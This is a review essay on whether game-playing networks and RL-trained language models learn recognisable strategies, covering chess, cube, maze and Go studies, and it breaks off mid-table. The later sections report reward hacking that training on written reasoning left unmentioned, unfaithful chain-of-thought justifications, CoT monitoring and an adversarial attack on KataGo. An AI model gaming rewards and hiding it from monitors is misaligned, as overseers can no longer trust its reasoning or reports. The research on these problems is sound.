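A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of Leela's network directly into its move-choosing output, to see what it would play if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, this produced the winning move at a middle layer, but the network's final output favored a different move. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they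 found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

The look-ahead seemed intact in forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of cases, this output was more favorable for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose.

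About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affect Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats, and found that late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, they recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

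The intervention may do more than recover solutions that the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so any push towards aggression should help. On the same set, the intervention solved a higher share of the forgotten puzzles, 62.4%, which suggests that it both recovers earlier solutions and helps by making play more aggressive.

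The late layers generally improve the network's play. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the last layer raised the playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo points. Its preference for safety usually helps but sometimes overrides a correct calculation. The training target doesn't explain these mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. A person who knew only the look-ahead mechanism would incorrectly predict the network's move in thousands of these positions.

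### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these studies start from something a chess player already knows, either a named concept or the solution to a puzzle. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts that people lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. A first version appeared in 2023 as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

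They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each, they compared the line that the search preferred with a clearly worse one, and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates the two:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. Among the directions that satisfy this, they wanted one with few large entries. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful direction also needs some gap between the two sides.) Each direction is a candidate concept, and positions where it separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples.

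The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the expected moves, trained it on some of the concept's examples and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement that the early copy rarely choose the expected moves removed 97.6% of the candidates by itself. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could reconstruct those directions as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

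Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts each. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's intended lines, but were given no name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
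|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but given these rises and falls, the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be chance but is weaker evidence than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

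A bigger problem is that the grandmaster study had no control group. The early copy of AlphaZero learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might teach a player to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. A second group that studied puzzles from mixed concepts would test this.

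### When a strategy becomes recognisable only after teaching

The usual test for an interpretable strategy is whether a person recognises it, and the taught concepts do not clearly pass. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king with a rook capture, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept behind this move as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies. For another concept, they say it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. A grandmaster who called one of its ideas "not natural" still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

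The strategies people recognise also change over time. For many years, experts thought the Berlin defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik and others showed how to play it. If a network had chosen it, an observer in 1990 might have reported a mistake, while an observer in 2010 might have recognised the same choice as a sound human opening. A failure to find human strategies in a network may therefore depend as much on which strategies the observer knows as on which ones the network has learned.

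Teachability widens the definition but can't replace it. The early copy of AlphaZero also learned these concepts from examples, but that didn't make them clear to a person. A grandmaster who learns to choose the right move but can't explain why may have acquired the same kind of skill, and the strategy would then be as opaque in the grandmaster as in the network. Each grandmaster may also have grouped the examples by an idea of their own that happened to produce the right moves.

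Schut and colleagues asked the grandmasters to write down their thoughts. A stricter test could extend this by having a grandmaster who has learned a concept describe it in words, without examples, to a second grandmaster who has not seen the puzzles. If the second player improved more than one given only general advice to look for surprising moves, the description would capture at least part of what AlphaZero's examples taught.

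## Reasoning steps in language models rewarded for correct answers

AlphaZero and the Sokoban networks started from random weights, but a language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in human text. That text includes worked solutions and forum posts in which someone notices a mistake and starts again. If the model later checks its work, it may have learned to do so from that text, even when the reward depends only on the final answer.

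### How a reward for the answer changes the steps

Suppose a model has to make 43 from the numbers 3, 5 and 8, using each once. It writes its attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with any working before the answer. In one attempt, it adds 5 and 8, multiplies by 3, gets 39 and stops. In another, it multiplies 5 by 8 and adds 3. A checking program ignores the working and gives a reward of 1 if the final expression is valid and equals 43, and 0 otherwise.

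Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each puzzle several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely. Other terms in the method keep each change small and the model close to an earlier version of itself.

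GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so a useful check and an irrelevant remark in the same successful attempt are reinforced equally. The check is reinforced more overall only because it appears in more of the successful attempts over thousands of puzzles. When every attempt at a puzzle fails, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. A model that solves a puzzle 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at 0.01% the chance falls to 0.16%. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally. In DeepCube, lightly scrambled starting positions provided those occasional successes.

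### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

The best-known example of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company's researchers made it by applying GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing that model worked examples of good reasoning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format, in which the reasoning comes first, between special markers. The prompt also told the model to reason before answering. The training therefore required written steps but did not specify their content or length.

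Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and the researchers report that it increasingly reflected on its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in these reflections.

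The paper illustrates the change with an "aha moment" from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, and some lines later writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. In the published excerpt, the new attempt begins the same way as the first, by squaring both sides and preparing to square them again. The excerpt stops before the answer, so it doesn't show whether the restart corrected anything.

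Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team later toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions and said more about the training data in response to peer reviewers' comments. Both changes matter because "aha" describes how the model's text reads, and the training data might explain why it reads that way.

DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, is weaker evidence of discovery than R1-Zero because its reasoning is easy to follow partly as a result of training for readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

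### Where the habits come from

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha" passages before any reinforcement learning. This suggests that the sudden rise in "wait" came from the model using an existing habit of self-correction more often, rather than from reinforcement learning creating the habit.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked which habits a model needs before this training helps. They used Countdown, the number puzzle described above, and looked for four habits. In the puzzle with 3, 5 and 8, they would look like this:

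| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking | 5 × 8 + 3 is 43, which matches the target |
| Backtracking | 13 × 3 is only 39, so try something else |
| Setting a subgoal | first make a number close to 43 |
| Working backwards | 43 − 3 is 40, so make 40 from 5 and 8 |

Two pretrained models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, went through identical reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown the habits from the start, while Llama mostly had not. Training Llama on a few examples of the habits before reinforcement learning allowed it to catch up. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the habits. The examples evidently helped more by showing Llama how to search, which it had not learned from the reward alone, than by giving it solutions.

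Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can go beyond what pretraining supplies. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) review both sides in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Given enough attempts at each problem, models without this training solved more problems than the trained ones. Shao and colleagues (2026) found that even rewards unrelated to correctness can improve accuracy by drawing out abilities from pretraining. On the other side, Wen and colleagues (2025) report that rewards for correct answers encourage correct reasoning, and *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that its starting version failed on every attempt.

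Du and colleagues found 29 school-level problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely next token, and right afterwards. They then gave the original model up to 64 varied attempts at each problem.

| Attempts | Share of the 29 problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

The original model could reach all of these solutions. But the problems were fairly easy for it, as it succeeded in nearly one in four attempts, and a model can also reach a correct number through faulty reasoning.

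The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will complete all ten in about one attempt in 1,000, so 64 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model will succeed about 60% of the time. Judged by 64 attempts, it has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step half the time. For a puzzle solver, this improvement may matter more than learning a new kind of step, since most of the difficulty is in combining familiar moves.

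### Which internal features change

Du and colleagues also looked inside a model during reinforcement learning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active "features" from a long list, many of which correspond to something a person can name. Normally, researchers train a new autoencoder for each copy of a model, and feature 100 in one has nothing to do with feature 100 in another. Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activations from 13 copies saved over 600 training steps, so each of its 12,288 features kept the same meaning throughout. They measured the change in each feature by

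$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(\text{end}) - \bar a_f(\text{start}),$$

where *ā* is the feature's average activation.

Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step, while those that weakened respond to connecting words and to the things and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

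To find out what these changes did, the researchers scored answers in two ways. The strict score, like the reward, counted a correct answer only if it was in the required format, while the lenient score accepted any format. They also added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
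| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The strict score more than tripled, while the lenient score rose by only about three points. The confidence intervals imply about 120 test questions, so the lenient score's rise amounts to about four more correct answers and could be due to chance. The model had mainly learned where to put the answer, but a researcher who saw only the reward would have concluded that it had become much better at mathematics.

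Longer training had a larger effect, and after another 2,000 steps the lenient score had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that the model depends on for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient score on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only about six points of a 34-point gain. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the original model, so training seems to have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start.

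A comparison with prompting suggests that problem difficulty matters too. On school problems, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly level with the trained model's 76.0%. On competition-style problems, the same method raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, still far below the trained model's 61.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that short training mainly draws out existing abilities, and that longer training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve. That is probably the best-supported position for small models in 2026, though their causal tests were clear at 1.5 billion weights but inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

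### Cube solvers with a controlled education

Nobody can list everything a large language model learned from its pretraining text. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training small transformers only on Rubik's Cubes. Each network receives the colours of a scrambled cube and outputs a sequence of moves. It is not shown the cube after each move, so it has to keep track of the changing colours internally.

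The networks first learned to imitate shortest solutions, so they were not trained on outcomes alone. Some also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, before or alongside imitation. The final stage was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. The results below are for the 3×3×3 cube, where a solution counted if it was at most three moves longer than the shortest.

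| Training before reinforcement learning | Imitation, half the data | Imitation, all the data | Half the data, then GRPO on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Reinforcement learning helped more than further imitation in every comparison, and most when the network had been trained to predict colours. On the 2×2×2 cube, the gains were largest on hard positions. In the best run that split its data between colour prediction and imitation, GRPO raised the success rate from 15.8% to 63.8% on cubes nine moves from solved.

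Gupta and colleagues measured how well each network kept track of the cube by training linear probes to read the colour of each square from its activations. Without colour training, the probes were right 39% of the time on the small cube and 56% on the large one. A little colour training raised the figure for the small cube to 75%. Random guessing among six colours gives 17%, and a high score is slightly easier to get on the large cube because its six centre squares never change. They also replaced the cube encoded in the activations with a different one. Networks with colour training more often chose a move that suited the substitute, so they were using the encoded cube to choose moves.

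Across 41 networks that differed only in their amount of colour training, probe accuracy correlated with the improvement from GRPO at 0.80 on the small cube and 0.35 on the large one. Excluding the networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that the weakest networks behave differently. On the small cube, these networks almost never find a solution, so GRPO has no successes to reinforce. A network with no colour training solved 0.01% of cubes both before and after GRPO, while the best network improved from 12.9% to 37.7%.

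The correlation doesn't show that a better internal representation of the cube causes the larger gain, because more colour training also made the networks better solvers before GRPO began. On the large cube, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with this starting performance. When a network succeeds more often, for whatever reason, GRPO has more correct solutions to reinforce. A fairer test would compare networks with equal starting accuracy and different probe scores.

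Tracking the positions of the cube's pieces is not in itself a strategy, because a person following the layer-by-layer method and a program following a table of shortest solutions both have to do it. The probes decode individual colours, and nobody has yet tested these networks for blocks, layers or other milestones.

### Values that do not decide the action

A model can also contain useful information about its options and fail to use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a navigation puzzle on a 5×5 grid without training them on it. Each model saw only the four neighbouring squares, remembered what it had seen, and had 24 steps to reach a goal. The best of the three succeeded 58% of the time, and all of them often walked back and forth between the same squares.

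The researchers trained linear probes to read the value of each possible move from the models' activations. A move's value was based on the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, where the probe compared pairs of products, only the probe was right in about 40% to 44% of cases, and only the model was right in about 8% to 13%.

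The probe may have partly computed the move values itself instead of reading them from the model. Luo and colleagues found that the map was easy to read from the activations, so a probe trained on 1,200 maps with the right answers could learn to turn the map into move values even if the model didn't. The probe ranked moves correctly where a detour made straight-line distance misleading, but that doesn't rule this out. Their interventions are more informative. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. A different direction, found by measuring how activations change when the options' values change, worked better and raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

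Leela's forgotten chess puzzles showed a similar gap, in a network that had been trained on its game.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Researchers may still need probes when a model writes out its steps, because the reward in outcome-only training doesn't depend on whether those steps describe the model's computation. For the puzzle with 3, 5 and 8, a model might recognise 5 × 8 + 3 at once, then write out three failed attempts before giving it. Another model might need those attempts to find the answer. Both would receive the same reward for the same text. To tell them apart, a researcher could change the text partway through, for instance by replacing 40 with 41, and see whether the answer changes.

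Some computation about future words never appears in the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could detect the coming rhyme in the activations at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its completions. The others kept attending to the rhyming word itself. The probes alone would have suggested that all three models planned the rhyme at the line break.

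Models also write justifications for answers they reached in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models contradict themselves when asked a question and its reverse, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, while giving a plausible argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test catches only contradictions, so it would miss a model that always guesses the same way and then invents a consistent argument.

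A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave 11 models hints about the answers to questions. The models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when the hint required a calculation. A long calculation is hard to complete without writing down intermediate results, so traces of the hint end up in the text. The text may become less trustworthy as models do more computation between tokens. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

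Training can also teach a model to write less about what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google's researchers examined a small, non-production training run for signs of *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that training directly on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

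At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained somewhat informative. But if the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2), while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In that case, most of the 61% drop in suspicious words must have come from the model using fewer of them per hack. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the shortcuts were becoming more common.

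## Whether success at a puzzle implies a human-like strategy

A simple argument would make much of the work with probes and interventions unnecessary. It has three premises:

1. The puzzle has structure that makes it solvable.
2. A network too small to memorise the positions must use that structure to solve new ones.
3. The structure it uses is the structure that people have names for.

If all three are true, any network that reliably solves unfamiliar positions has a strategy that a person would recognise.

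The claim that puzzles have usable structure is the safest of these. On the cube, the move R affects the pieces on the right face in the same way in every position, so whatever a solver learns about R in one position carries over to the others. A puzzle would lack this property if each move led from each position to an arbitrary other one. Solving it would take a complete table or a blind search, and few people would want to play it. Some of a puzzle's structure also appears in any good solution, regardless of what produced it. For example, conjugates appear in optimal cube solutions.

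### How much the network has to contribute

A table with one move for each position of the Rubik's Cube would fill about 19 million terabytes, while a network with ten million 32-bit weights takes up 40 megabytes. A network that helps to solve random cubes therefore can't have memorised the moves and must generalise. But its estimates may only need to be rough, because search can make up for their errors.

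*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) compares search programs with reinforcement learning and language models on small grid puzzles written in PuzzleScript, a language for designing such games. The search programs try out moves without learning, examine at most a million positions, and can use a rough distance to the goal that the software computes from the game's winning condition. In Sokoban, for example, this might be the sum of each box's distance to the nearest target. On a selected set of games, simple search was surprisingly competitive with the other two methods. Many levels were fairly easy for search but hard for the trained agents, even though those agents received a reward whenever the same rough distance fell. When a solver that combines a network with search succeeds on puzzles like these, that is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

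For the cube, by contrast, a blind search with DeepCubeA's budget of 6.6 million positions could cover every position only up to six moves from the scrambled cube, and a typical solution takes more than 21. DeepCubeA therefore needs its network to guide the search, so the premise about memory holds there. But the network does this by estimating the distance to the solved cube, and an estimate can be good without being made up of parts that people have names for.

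### Puzzles that outcome-only training did not solve

The argument applies only to networks that succeed, and many do not. *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) turned a popular collection of 40 logic puzzles into a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the puzzles can be solved without guesswork. The researchers trained standard algorithms on the easiest small versions, with a reward only at the end of each attempt and a limit of 10,000 moves.

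Three of the best-performing algorithms solved between 61% and 71% of the test puzzles. Four others did worse than choosing moves at random. No algorithm could solve Loopy, Pearl, Pegs, Unruly or Solo (Sudoku), and on Tracks, Map and Flip they either failed or did about as well as chance.

People solve Sudoku by a series of small deductions, so these failures don't show that the puzzles lack structure. PPO failed on the cube because it never reached a reward, and the same may have happened here. When Estermann and colleagues blocked moves that had no effect, an agent learned to solve Pegs, although random play without this help never solved it. The agent had therefore failed earlier at least partly because it didn't explore enough.

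The researchers also tested whether agents could transfer what they had learned to larger puzzles. They chose three puzzles that random moves solve fairly often at the small size. In Netslide, the player slides rows and columns to reconnect a network. In Same Game, the player removes groups of matching tiles, and in Untangle, the player moves points until no lines cross. The table gives the share of puzzles that the PPO agents solved.

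| Puzzle | Small and large sizes | Trained and tested on small | Trained and tested on large | Trained on small, tested on large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netslide | 2×3, 3×3 | 100% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| Same Game | 2×3, 5×5 | 100% | 30.5% | 9.4% |
| Untangle | 4 points, 6 points | 100% | 96.2% | 87.3% |

(The agents in the last column used a different network, which can accept puzzles of any size.)

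Untangle agents evidently learned something that works at both sizes. The Same Game agents tested for transfer had solved 99.8% of the small puzzles, but their method mostly failed on the large ones. The Netslide result is harder to interpret. The worst transferred agent solved 11.2% of the large puzzles, about what random moves achieve, so an agent trained directly on the large size had learned nothing useful either. A low score after transfer can mean that the agent's method depends on size or that the larger puzzle is much harder.

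More recent work has improved transfer by changing the network and the reward. *Beyond Interpolation* (Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues, 2025) represents six of the puzzles, including Loopy and Unruly, as graphs. Each square or edge that the player can change is a node, and the network applies the same calculation at every node, so it can run on a puzzle of any size. The researchers tested their agents on puzzles up to 16 times larger than those in training, and report better generalisation than earlier methods.

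A method that works on much larger puzzles must use some of their structure, but it could differ greatly from a person's method. In Loopy, the player draws a single closed loop on a grid, and numbers in some squares give how many of their sides belong to the loop. People work out which edges the numbers force. Grillo and colleagues used graphs with nodes that can show whether the current drawing breaks a rule, and chose puzzles in which no move can make the puzzle impossible to finish. An agent could therefore use the puzzle's structure without deducing anything, by changing edges near broken rules until no rule was broken.

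### Cheese and corners

A simple maze game gives a clearer example of a network not using the structure people name. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the cheese. In training, the walls changed from level to level, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went past it to the empty corner.

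They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To distinguish it from a breakdown, they test whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of responses with no goal. In a small grid world, the path of an agent heading for the old location of its target was about eight million times more probable under the goal explanation. The fixed-response explanation fitted slightly better for an agent that got stuck after starting from a new place. The mouse's strategy matched a person's in that it could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it differed in the destination it pursued.

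Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to go to the cheese when it was elsewhere in the maze, but location still influenced them unless the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent from this series that was trained with the cheese always in the top right 5×5 squares. This agent has 3.5 million weights and was trained on 100,000 mazes.

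Researchers tested the agent on 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance improved the prediction even when the researchers accounted for the walking distance. For a person who knows where the cheese is, only the walking distance matters, because the agent can't go through walls. The agent's rule seems closer to "go to the cheese if it looks near, otherwise head for the corner".

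#### Steering the mouse

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the cheese's location.

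The researchers then edited single activations, out of 32,768 at that point in the network. Each channel is a 16×16 grid laid over the maze. Setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner, and poorly for distant ones.

The measure of this control was the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. At 0.695 per move, the mouse has only about a 3% chance of completing a ten-move path without straying (0.695¹⁰), although it can recover from stray moves. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

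Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}).$$

The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting this difference (α = −1) restores the no-cheese activations at that square, so an effect there is expected. Two other results are more informative. The same subtraction made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese at forks elsewhere in the maze, and a difference calculated in one maze could work in another. Adding the difference (α = 1) did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. A similar vector for the top right corner showed the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese difference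 and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

These experiments show that the network represents where the cheese is and that this representation influences the route. They don't establish that the 11 channels contain a goal, because a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would also need to know its location. The choice between cheese and corner may happen elsewhere in the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to mazes with several targets. It attributes the choice to regions of strong negative activation that become more positive as the agent collects items, rather than to a specialised channel for each target.

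#### More varied training

One remedy is to train on levels where pursuing the substitute goal doesn't achieve the intended one. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end. Agents trained only on such levels usually ran to the end and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

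Even a single agent may have more than one substitute goal. The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses moves and another that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A description of this agent's strategy would therefore have to specify which component it refers to.

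### Circular groups in Go

A defender of the argument could blame the maze agents' training, which covered only a narrow range of levels. That explanation is harder to apply to Go programs, which have played millions of varied games and beat every human professional.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are the group's *liberties*, and beginners learn to count them in their first lesson. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an opponent against a frozen copy of it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see its weights.

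The first successful opponent beat KataGo's network without search by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this, a second opponent exploited a deeper flaw by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, this opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games against a version that examined ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

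The opponent loses to amateur Go players. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

#### A concept that is right in nearly every game

KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one step per layer. Such a network could naturally count liberties by having each stone add its own to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other.

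Suppose a row of stones has one liberty at each end. A stone in the middle receives a count of one from the left and one from the right, for a correct total of two. If the row closes into a ring, the counts keep circulating. Each lap adds the same two liberties again, so the total rises to four, then six, and a ring that is about to be captured looks safe. To avoid this, the network would have to do a more complicated calculation that keeps track of which liberties it had already counted.

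Wu supports this explanation with edited positions. Cutting the ring removes KataGo's error, even if the stones inside remain surrounded, and the error appears whether the liberties are inside or outside the ring. Nobody has traced the counting through the weights, and Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation. However, Wang and colleagues found a few channels in layer 26 whose activations differ sharply between a position with a ring and the same position with one stone changed to break the ring.

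Wu estimates that vulnerable large rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. If a program lost every such game that it would otherwise have won, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A difference that small would take about a million evenly matched games to reach two standard errors. Ordinary games therefore give a researcher almost no chance of noticing the flaw and provide little training signal to correct it.

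#### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings. The improved program resisted the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against it and tried two other defences. One was to train attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The other was to build a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can pass information directly between distant points on the board. The table shows how often the new attackers won when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

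| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
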